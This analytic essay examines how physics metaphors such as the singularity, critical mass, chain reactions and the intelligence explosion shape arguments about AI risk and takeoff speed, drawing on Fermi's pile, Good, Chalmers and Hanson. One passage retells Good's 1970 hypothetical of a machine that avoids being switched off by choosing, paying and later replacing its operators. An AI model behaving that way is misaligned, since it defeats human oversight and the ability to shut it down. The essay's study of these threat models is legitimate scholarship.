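# Explosion, singularity and phase transition: physics metaphors in thinking about AI risk

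## What a borrowed physical term carries into an argument

People who write about advanced AI have taken several of their main terms from physics and mathematics, including a chain reaction or explosion of machine intelligence, a critical mass, a singularity with an event horizon around it, and phase transitions in what a trained system can do. Most other comparisons for AI concern what the technology is or what it is for. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies, among them brain, alien, tool and electricity. The physical terms concern how fast AI will progress, whether progress will jump, whether there is a point at which everything changes, and how much anybody can know beforehand. Much of the argument about AI risk depends on these questions, because the answers determine how long people would have to notice and correct a mistake.

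The computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the term "singularity" in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a kind of singularity, a change as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has no earlier example of the word in this sense. Taken literally, the comparison means only that people today cannot see past the transition. A reader who knows a little about black holes will probably infer more. Things fall into a black hole faster and faster, nothing that crosses its edge comes back, and at its centre the equations of general relativity give infinite values. Vinge mentions none of this in the comparison, but it is easy to conclude from it that progress will speed up without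 limit and that there is a line humanity can cross only once.

Philosophers call the field that a comparison draws on its source, and the field under discussion its target. Here the source is physics or mathematics and the target is AI progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes an argument that starts from known similarities between source and target and concludes that some further feature of the source, or one like it, also belongs to the target. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the support for it varies widely. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because similar equations describe both. With weaker support, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that because other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, it was not unreasonable to think they had inhabitants.

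In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished such cases using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The *positive analogy* contains the features that source and target share, the *negative analogy* those on which they differ, and the *neutral analogy* those nobody has checked yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates this by comparing a gas to a crowd of billiard balls. Molecules and billiard balls both have mass, but only billiard balls have colours. One would have to investigate whether molecules scatter off one another as balls of the same cross-section would.

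Scientists value the neutral part of an analogy because it gives them something to test. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, which has one electron, but failed for atoms with more than one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* uses Hesse's terms to describe this failure: the neutral analogies proved negative. The neutral part can also mislead scientists. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks and spent years searching the light that atoms give off for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. Quantum theory eventually explained the light differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy becomes permanent because researchers start to construct data that conform to it.

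Hesse also set conditions for an acceptable argument from analogy, which Bartha (2015) summarises in *Analogy in the natural sciences*. Some of the similarities must be observable. The features must be causally related within both the source and the target, and the target must not lack anything essential to the source. Hesse's example is an argument that people live on the Moon because it resembles the Earth. Both are spheres, but being round doesn't help people survive, and the Moon lacks the atmosphere they need.

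Vinge's comparison does poorly on the causal condition. Gravity hides the inside of a black hole by letting no light out. Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that the future would be hidden because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. Since the causes are different, the black hole is no evidence for the forecast, which has to rest on Vinge's point about minds. The comparison still helps convey what Vinge meant. But the infinite values and the point of no return belong to the neutral analogy at best, and a reader who treats them as established is relying only on the word "singularity".

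### From metaphor to model

The same word can be a metaphor in one text and name a mathematical model in another. A metaphor is a high-level comparison, evocative and open-ended, such as Bartha's example "Heat is a fluid." A mathematical model specifies quantities and relates them in equations, so anyone can work out what follows, and measurement can show that the result is wrong and by how much. The philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones concluded from this difference that we should judge an analogy by how similar its source and target are, and a model by how well it helps us make sense of the data.

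Writing the equation down also exposes choices that the metaphor leaves vague. Someone can predict an "explosion" of AI without saying what is exploding, but to write a growth equation they have to pick a quantity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, surveys more than a dozen growth models and values them largely because their makers have to show their assumptions.

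A metaphor can become a model. Hesse distinguished material analogies, which are based on shared or similar features, from formal ones, in which the same equations describe both fields, as they do for a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit. If the equations of a nuclear chain reaction also described AI systems that improve AI systems, anything physicists had derived from them would apply to those systems too, even if a nuclear reactor has little else in common with a computer. But someone would first have to show that the equations fit, and using the phrase "chain reaction" doesn't show this.

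### Three growth curves

Three equations cover most of what people mean when they call AI progress explosive, or deny that it is. In all of them, x is some measure of capability, x0 is its starting value, t is time, a is a positive constant, and dx/dt is the speed at which x rises. The growth rate is that speed divided by x, or growth in percentage terms.

*Exponential* growth follows dx/dt = ax, with the solution x = x0·e^(at). The relative growth rate is always a, so every doubling takes the same time, ln 2/a, or about 0.69/a.

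*Hyperbolic* growth follows dx/dt = ax². The proportional growth rate is ax, so it rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x0 − 1/x = at, so x = x0/(1 − a·x0·t). As t approaches 1/(a·x0), the denominator approaches zero and x grows past every finite value. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Doubling from any level x takes 1/(2ax), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Any fixed power of x above 1 also leads to a singularity, but the square is the easiest case to solve.

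*Logistic* growth follows dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K), where K is a ceiling, and its solution is x = K/(1 + (K/x0 − 1)·e^(−at)). Far below the ceiling, 1 − x/K is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. Doubling from level x takes (1/a)·ln[2(K − x)/(K − 2x)]. This time lengthens as x rises and becomes infinite at K/2, so x cannot double again once it reaches half the ceiling.

In the table, *x* is 1 in year 0, the logistic ceiling is 10, and each curve has its own value of *a*, chosen so that the first doubling takes two years.

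| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.73 |
| 3.5 | 3.36 | 8.00 | 3.15 |
| 3.75 | 3.67 | 16.00 | 3.37 |
| 4 | 4.00 | no finite value | 3.60 |
| 8 | 16.00 | no finite value | 7.40 |
| 16 | 256.00 | no finite value | 9.86 |

The exponential doubles every two years. The hyperbola's doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many fit before the end of year four. The logistic curve doubles after 2 years, then after another 2.4 and another 4.4, and never doubles a fourth time. The hyperbolic column matches a toy model devised in 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) retells. In the model, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, so each doubling of speed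 halves the wait for the next. Nearly everyone who works with such equations expects them to stop describing the world before any real quantity becomes infinite.

The three columns are nearly the same for the first two years, and the hyperbola is the lowest at year one. A researcher with noisy measurements from that period could not distinguish an explosion from a curve that levels off at 10. Shrinking doubling times in later data would not establish that a singularity is ahead either. A quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, with the rate rising by 10 percentage points every month, eventually grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on every date.

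Whether growth counts as accelerating can also depend on the choice of x. Chess programs have gained Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength, at a roughly steady pace. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning, and that the programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

### Four claims that arrive together

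A physical term usually brings more than one claim about AI progress with it. Four need separate names.

- *Acceleration*: the growth rate of AI capability itself rises. A steady exponential does not qualify, although people often call it accelerating because the amount added each year keeps growing.
- *Discontinuity*: capability jumps far above what the earlier trend predicted. Growth can be very fast and still follow its trend.
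- *Threshold*: there is a value of some quantity at which a system's behaviour changes in kind.
- *Unpredictability*: nobody can usefully forecast, before some event, what will follow it.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. The hyperbola accelerates to infinity, but it is smooth at every moment before then. The rule doesn't change at any value of x, and anyone who knows a and x0 can calculate the date of the singularity in advance.

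Boiling water, by contrast, has a threshold and a sudden jump in volume, but the change is predictable and does not accelerate. Water swells by about 4% between 20 °C and 99 °C, and that trend gives no reason to expect that at 100 °C, at sea-level pressure, it turns into steam with some 1,600 times the volume. Yet the boiling point is so well known that cooks rely on it every day. On a steady burner, boiling a kettle dry takes more than six times as long as bringing it from room temperature to the boil.

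Weather is hard to forecast more than a week or two ahead because small errors in the starting measurements grow, and it would be just as hard in an unchanging climate. Sandberg describes a similar economic model by Hamacher, in which supply and demand alternately set a product's price and quantity. With some supply curves, prices and quantities become chaotic even without economic growth, and uncertainty about the starting point increases exponentially until forecasts are worthless.

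A threshold can also be crossed without acceleration or a jump. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate and eventually exceeds it. Observers may still perceive a jump, because people notice small differences in intelligence near their own level and are much less sensitive to differences far below it.

Yudkowsky (2007), an early and influential writer on AI risk, sorted talk of the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Their moderate versions support one another, but their strong versions conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computing power to the year 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon view, which holds that nobody can predict anything past the arrival of smarter-than-human minds. It also contradicts the strong explosion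 view, which holds that such minds would have outpaced today's trend long before then.

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. One of them is the inflexion point of a logistic curve, where growth begins to slow down, which is close to the opposite of what most people mean. The confusion has also misled some critics, who assumed that the idea required a mathematical infinity and dismissed it as unphysical. *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses a more precise definition, in which a singularity hypothesis specifies a quantity and claims that its growth will accelerate and that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. "Discontinuity" there covers more than a jump above trend, but the step from acceleration to discontinuity still needs its own argument.

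*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It is called "hard" or "fast" if the period is short and "soft" or "slow" if it is long. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Neither term commits its user to any of the four claims. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts as recursive self-improvement even cases in which people still do almost all the work, or in which the gains soon taper off. A takeoff could be hard without acceleration if capability doubled every week, since that is plain exponential growth at a constant rate. If AI research ran ten times as fast as people alone could manage, each year would bring a decade's worth of their progress, but the curve would have the same shape.

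## The nuclear chain reaction and critical mass

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compared minds to atomic piles, early nuclear reactors made of stacked uranium and graphite. He was answering an objection taken from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On that view, a machine given an idea will respond for a while and then fall quiet. Turing likened this to a neutron entering a pile below critical size, where it causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would probably grow until it destroyed the pile. Most human minds seemed "subcritical" to him, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical", like the small proportion of minds in which one idea may grow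 into a whole theory.

In Turing's version, ideas multiply inside one mind. He wanted to know whether a machine could be original, and he drew no conclusion about how fast machines would improve or whether they would design their successors. He called the passage about the pile one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not offer it as evidence. Earlier in the paper, he had dismissed as very superficial a popular comparison between computers and nervous systems based on both being electrical, and advised readers to look for "mathematical analogies of function" instead. The pile could supply such an analogy, because a single number determines whether its reaction dies out or grows.

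### The multiplication factor

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split. This process, called fission, releases energy and, on average, between two and three new neutrons. Some of these escape from the pile, other nuclei absorb some without splitting, and the rest cause further fissions. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so *k* rises as the pile grows.

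The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which k reaches 1. It holds only "under given conditions", in the words of an official account on Atomic Archive, and depends heavily on conditions such as the quality of the graphite. Enrico Fermi led the team that built the first pile to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. His paper *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) reported that one manufacturer's graphite gave a k about 0.7% higher than another's. The finished pile's k exceeded 1 by only 0.06%.

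Suppose a steady source adds one neutron to a pile per generation, a generation being the time from one round of fissions to the next. If k is 0.9994, the number of neutrons levels off at 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k), or about 1,667. If k is 1.0006, the same sum grows without limit. The number of neutrons eventually doubles every ln 2/ln k generations, or about every 1,156 generations, until something not included in the equation stops the growth.

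The two piles behave much alike at first. If both start empty, the first holds about 830 neutrons after 1,156 generations and the second about 1,670. After ten times as many generations, the second holds roughly a thousand times as many neutrons as the first. So crossing k = 1 changes the reaction's long-term outcome, but the growth rate passes smoothly through zero. When Fermi's team pulled a control rod one centimetre past the critical position, the reaction took hours to double.

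The speed also depends on how long a generation lasts. Most neutrons from fission are "prompt" and appear almost at once. A small fraction are "delayed", because they come from fission products that take time to decay. In a US Department of Energy handbook, *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* puts this fraction at 0.65% for uranium-235, and *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* puts the average delay at 12.5 seconds. If a prompt generation lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, the average generation time for all neutrons is about 0.08 seconds, nearly all of it due to the delayed ones. At k = 1.0006 the reaction then doubles in about a minute and a half. Fermi observed a doubling about every minute. If prompt neutrons alone gave the same k, the reaction would double about every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to control by hand.

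Delayed neutrons set the pace of the reaction only while it can't be sustained without them. Once k exceeds 1 by about 0.65%, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and physicists call the pile prompt critical. Fermi's pile went less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical.

### The Chicago pile as an argument about AI

Yudkowsky retold the story of this pile in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He was replying to people who doubted that machine intelligence could ever rise explosively because AI research had a reputation for being very slow. Physics had once looked slow too. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of power from splitting atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later Fermi's team was stacking uranium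 and graphite in a squash court under the stands of a Chicago sports field.

On 2 December 1942 Fermi had his colleagues pull out the last control rod in steps. After the first step he pointed to where the radiation trace would level off, and a few minutes later it levelled off there. Before the final step he said the trace would keep climbing, and it did.

Yudkowsky drew two lessons. The first is that people should not confuse the speed of AI research with the speed of an AI once it is built. Physicists took years to build the pile, but after that the reaction ran on the timescale of nuclear interactions. The second is that a tiny change in how many new improvements each one leads to, from an average of 0.9994 to 1.0006, would completely change the outcome. The physicists crossed the equivalent threshold in the pile while adding material slowly and steadily. He argued that an AI's capability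 might therefore leap even if the effort behind it rises smoothly, so humanity can't count on warning far in advance and has to solve the safety problem beforehand.

The pile appears again in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The tale puts most weight on a third moral, that theory has to come before the experiment. The pile stood in a major city without a containment building, and high-school dropouts had done much of the stacking. It did no harm because Fermi understood the reaction, including the delayed neutrons, and knew where to stop. The tale argues that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well.

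The moral about speed is right but limited. Rutherford was judging from what experiments had achieved, and he did not know of a mechanism that would change his conclusion. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of one, the chain reaction, within about a year. (Anderson, who worked on Fermi's pile, dates the idea to eight years before Fermi built the pile.) But the pile is a poor example of a process that escapes its makers' control. Its reaction doubled about once a minute, and Fermi could hold it steady by occasionally moving a rod a centimetre or two. Yudkowsky explains the delayed neutrons himself, yet his moral refers to interactions much faster than human thought. He adds that transistors are also much faster than neurons, but a cycle of AI improvement can't run faster than its slowest necessary step, which may be a training run lasting weeks.

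The arithmetic behind the lesson about thresholds is also correct, but it doesn't imply a sudden jump. With k fixed at 1.0006, the reaction grows exponentially at a constant rate, with no discontinuity in the neutron count. People who apply these terms to AI often add features that the Chicago pile did not have. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) describes a possible "fast takeoff" in which progress reaches a critical mass and then "accelerates rapidly and unpredictably". Fermi's reaction did not accelerate in this way, and he correctly predicted the layer at which the pile would become critical. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, explained AI "criticality" in a speech as the moment when a model can train a stronger successor without people, and said that "once lit, it does not stop", whereas any one of the pile's cadmium control strips could stop its reaction.

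The growth rate would rise only if the multiplication factor k rose as the reaction proceeded. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes this as a danger Fermi could have overlooked, with some unknown effect increasing k as the neutrons multiplied. An AI that gets better at improving AI resembles a pile that adds bricks to itself. Its progress might well accelerate, but the argument for this has to rest on facts about AI research, because ordinary fission provides no example of it.

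### How much warning the pile gave

Fermi's team knew before 2 December roughly where the threshold lay, because they had been counting neutrons as the pile grew. Uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously, which provided a steady source. Every night the team left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. The table gives some of Fermi's results, where *A* is the foil's activity and *R* is an effective radius of the pile in centimetres.

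| Layers built | A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 23 | 119 | 294 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no limit | – |

The activity rises ever more steeply, and it is hard to see from that column alone where it will become infinite. So Fermi also plotted R²/A. If k would only just reach 1 in an infinitely large pile, A would grow in proportion to R² and the ratio would stay constant. With better materials the ratio falls, reaching zero at the size where the pile becomes critical. A straight line through the values for layers 15 and 36 reaches zero at about layer 49. A line through those for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero at about layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. The early estimate erred on the safe side by predicting criticality too soon. Well before that layer the team inserted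 cadmium strips, and from then on they took them out once a day to check how close the pile was to critical.

Yudkowsky has used the same pile to argue that precursors give little warning. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and will already be changing the world. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky replied that an almost critical pile had existed before the first critical one: "Yes, one hour earlier." He added that people had built nuclear systems before that, but that these produced little net power.

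Someone who judged nuclear physics by the power it produced would have noticed nothing in November 1942 and little in December, when Chicago Pile-1 reached about half a watt on its first run. Christiano's argument needs precursors that already have large effects, and the pile had almost none. It is a good counterexample to the general rule that a nearly finished technology has nearly the full impact.

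However, the hour understates how much warning there was. The counts had been rising for weeks, and anyone with the data and Fermi's method could have predicted which layer would make the pile critical. The pile therefore supports the claim that warning of a threshold may be absent from the effects most people watch and visible only to those who know what to measure, but not the broader claim that a threshold arrives without warning.

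### Theory, measurement and the missing k

Fermi used theory to choose R²/A as the quantity to plot, but theory alone would have put the threshold in the wrong place. His team had measured k for each combination of materials in smaller, subcritical piles and designed the full pile from the results. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that the earlier values of k had probably been too low by 0.003 or 0.004, at least five times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile's k exceeded 1. Underestimating k was dangerous because the pile could become critical earlier than expected, but the team discovered the error safely because they were counting neutrons as they built.

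Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement contrasts Fermi's understanding with the sort of safety measures that bureaucrats know how to demand. The contrast is somewhat overdrawn. Besides the strips that people moved by hand, Fermi's pile had an automatic control rod and two safety rods, which magnets released if the neutron intensity passed a set limit. An emergency rod shut the pile down on the morning of 2 December, before it went critical. In the supplement, Fermi ended the first critical run himself after 28 minutes, but Fermi reported that the automatic safety device interrupted it.

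Fermi's understanding also had limits, which the supplement acknowledges. In the Castle Bravo test, a thermonuclear bomb gave three times its expected yield because the designers had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would stay inert. A comparable surprise in 1942 could have left part of Chicago uninhabitable. OSTI, the US government's scientific information office, quotes the Atomic Energy Commission's historians, who called the 1942 experiment a "gamble" even though Fermi's calculations had persuaded his superior that a runaway reaction was impossible. The history therefore only partly supports "theory before experiment", because the theory was good enough to make careful measurements possible, but those measurements were then used to correct it.

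AI has no such theory. To define k for self-improvement, someone would have to say what counts as one improvement. Fissions of uranium-235 are nearly interchangeable, and the thousandth causes as many successors on average as the first. One improvement to an AI system may save 1% of its computing costs and another may make a new kind of task possible, and each may make the next one easier or harder to find. Five years after the pile chapter, Yudkowsky (2013) still listed the returns on reinvesting intelligence among his open questions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The nearest counterpart anyone has tried to measure is the returns parameter r, which relates gains in software to cumulative research effort. Nobody has shown that AI progress follows the pile's equation, so in Hesse's terms the analogy is still material and not formal.

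Experts on AI also disagree far more than nuclear physicists did. The journalist Stephen Witt (2025) observes in *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* that physicists concluded within months of fission's discovery that it could be used to build a bomb. A decade of debate has produced no comparable consensus on the dangers of AI.

Yudkowsky has long seen the lack of a precise model of AI as a reason for more fear. In a draft of the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that physicists can use a precisely confirmed model to rule out some proposed disasters, and that nobody can do this for AI, which makes AI catastrophes "more worrisome, not less". *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* turns the point into a dialogue about a world in which nobody understands why the bricks warm one another. Simplicio sees no reason to stop while scientists can't agree where the danger begins. Salviati replies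 that if they can't calculate that point, they don't yet know what they are doing. When Simplicio objects that every such process eventually reaches a limit, Salviati answers that the limit need not be low.

This is a good reply to Simplicio, because disagreement about where a threshold lies is not evidence that it is far away. The designers of Fermi's pile expected its threshold to be higher than it was. But both speakers already know that the bricks warm one another, so they have evidence of a self-reinforcing process. Not knowing k for AI isn't evidence of such a process, and k could stay below 1.

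In the supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers "Probably" and gives separate reasons. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains in their gross anatomy and are three or four times larger, yet only humans have reached the Moon. Recursive self-improvement would also be a feedback loop, and feedback loops commonly produce thresholds. The strength of these arguments depends on biology and AI research, and the comparison with the pile doesn't strengthen them. Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument doesn't depend on a threshold. They expect AI that surpasses people to be fatal whether it arrives quickly or slowly, and they value the idea of thresholds mainly as a reason to act early.

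Fermi's team could keep adding layers to the pile because they knew to watch k, the neutron multiplication factor, and knew at what value to stop. AI companies that set capability thresholds for their models have no equivalent of k. They have to choose both what to measure and where to set the threshold, which makes it harder to act early.

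## The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good worked under Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War. In December 1958 he gave a lecture for IBM, mostly about perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), ends by considering what would happen once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. People could use it to design a better one, and Good wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He put the word in quotation marks and did not say what kind of explosion he meant. He expected that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that people would no longer have to work. He thought the outcome could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing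 would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Good then gave a separate reason to expect a sudden change. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size", so only a "very short transition period" would separate having no very good machines from having a great many. Unlike the explosion, which comes from feedback, this short transition comes from a threshold in usefulness, so it could happen even if no machine ever designed another. Good favoured simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers because he thought this work would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

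"Critical size" suggests that Good was thinking of a nuclear reaction. He was not the first to link a critical size with an explosion. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes a 1949 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann, who said that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata, but that above it the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. Von Neumann had helped to design the plutonium bomb, so the nuclear comparison would have come easily to him. Good cited another of von Neumann's works on automata, but he may not have known of the 1949 lectures, which were not published until 1966.

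The other likely model for the phrase is "population explosion", which was common by the late 1950s. Machines that build machines resemble parents having children at least as much as they resemble neutrons splitting nuclei. Good mentions neither bombs nor population growth, and he may simply have used an everyday word for sudden growth. His reference to a critical size slightly favours the nuclear model.

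The two models can share the same equations but have different connotations. A population explosion takes decades, happens in many places at once and slows when people decide to have fewer children. Other writers described much the same prospect without using either comparison. Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1966 of "a rapid evolutionary process".

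### Good's premises

Good's better-known statement of the idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper draws on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Most of the paper concerns how groups of neurons might represent meaning. The argument about the explosion takes up only a few sentences and has four steps.

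1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two if better machines are possible at all. The fourth, the explosion itself, also requires successive improvements to be large or quick, and Good gave no reason to think they would be. Suppose that the first ultraintelligent machine takes a year to design a successor 1% better than itself, and that each further 1% takes twice as long as the last. Good's first three steps would all be true, but there would be no explosion, because the machines would have improved by less than 11%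 after a thousand years.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge's 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage with this proviso, but the philosopher David Chalmers leaves it out in *The Singularity* (2010). Without the proviso, Good seems to be making only a forecast about technology, when he was also saying, as he had in 1959, that the benefit depends on control.

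### Chalmers's restatement

Chalmers gave an argument with numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for systems that exceed the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to proceed.

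For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to have more intelligent children. A learning algorithm probably is, since its designers can improve it or train it for longer.

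The third premise is the explosion. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and the amount by which it exceeds its creator's intelligence δ. If every system can create another that is at least δ more intelligent than itself, the series eventually passes any given level, including AI++. If δ is 10% of the creator's intelligence, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

The argument for an intelligence explosion works only if more intelligence keeps bringing a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial. It fails if, for instance, an improvement of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, each better than the last, the total improvement would be only about 21%.

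Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Turing with an average human. He argues that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, partly because Turing could draw on a great deal of earlier mathematics and engineering. The comparison also covers only one step at the human level, so we can't infer from it whether the fortieth step would be as productive as the first.

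*The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers's 2012 response to 26 commentaries, tests his own argument against a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including teaching teachers. A superteacher could therefore teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anybody would accept this, yet the argument has the same form as Good's, so the form can't be what makes Good's conclusion believable. Chalmers suggests that proportionality may fail for teaching because of the limited capacity of the human brain, which wouldn't constrain the design of AI. He was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thinks the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on it.

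Chalmers also claims less about speed than the word "explosion" suggests. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Predicting anything faster requires the separate premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the brain. He therefore distinguishes three explosions, each of which could happen without the others: an intelligence explosion, a "population explosion" of AI researchers, and a "speed explosion", in which faster computers design still faster ones.

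Chalmers also shows how to state the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. The argument needs a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. An explosion in programming ability might bring one in scientific ability but do much less for wisdom or the ability to make peace. The word "explosion" tends to obscure this difference, because a blast affects everything near it.

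### What the word suggests

Besides speed, "explosion" suggests that the process starts in one place, destroys things and cannot be stopped once it has begun. Good's argument by itself supports none of these conclusions. His 1965 title refers to a single first machine, but in 1959 he had expected a great many exceedingly good machines to appear within a short time. He thought the outcome might be a Utopia.

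Good came to worry about whether people could stop such a machine, but for reasons unrelated to explosions. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog quotes, he discussed the proposal that people stand ready to switch off the machine's power. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well, and later replace them with robots. Good's machine is hard to stop because it persuades people, not because it acts faster than they can react, as a bomb does, so the problem would remain even if the machine improved very slowly.

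The word "explosion" also makes it easy to forget that someone has to decide to build each new generation. A nucleus splits whenever a suitable neutron hits it, but people may decline to build AI+, and AI+ systems may decline to build successors, perhaps because they see that it isn't in their interest. Chalmers thinks motives like these are the most likely reason an explosion might not happen. But the consensus among cadets and staff he spoke to at the West Point military academy was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. In that case, rivalry between countries keeps the process going.

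People who use the metaphor seldom mention that explosions end. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained 64 kilograms of uranium, and less than one kilogram of it underwent fission before the bomb blew itself apart. A model based on explosions would therefore need a limited supply of fuel and something that might end the reaction before the fuel ran out. For AI, the fuel might be electricity, computer chips or the stock of undiscovered improvements to software. Chalmers does note that most feedback loops in nature stall for lack of resources such as energy. He replies that foreseeable energy supplies will probably suffice for many generations of AI+, and that AI+ systems are likely to find more. That is a reasonable answer about energy, but it doesn't cover the possibility that good ideas run out.

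### Harder tasks

The economist Robin Hanson raised that possibility in 1998, in published comments on Vinge. He wrote that some people picture an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter. They assume that a smarter engineer works faster and that the task stays equally hard. The engineer's intelligence would then go to infinity in a finite time. But if the engineer makes the easiest improvements first, the task gets harder as those run out.

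Hanson gave several examples in which people became more capable without runaway growth. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers' productivity gains typically slow over time. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. Decades of improving computers had in effect made engineers much smarter, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not accelerated.

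These examples show that feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration. They are weaker evidence that AI progress won't accelerate, because in all of them people do most of the research, and human brains stay much the same. A better chip helps an engineer with some tasks but doesn't double the number of engineers. If software did all the research, better software would mean more researchers or better ones. We can learn little from these examples about whether that gain would outpace the rising difficulty of the work.

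Hanson also argued that a one-time drop in the cost of thinking, whether because minds are smarter or because they run faster, would make some kinds of production cheaper and give the economy a single jump. The growth rate would rise permanently only if the gain kept leading to further gains.

### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion at length in 2008, on the blog they then shared. They agreed that machine intelligence could change the world enormously, and Hanson thought the economy might one day double in weeks. They disagreed mainly about whether one small project could pull far ahead of everyone else.

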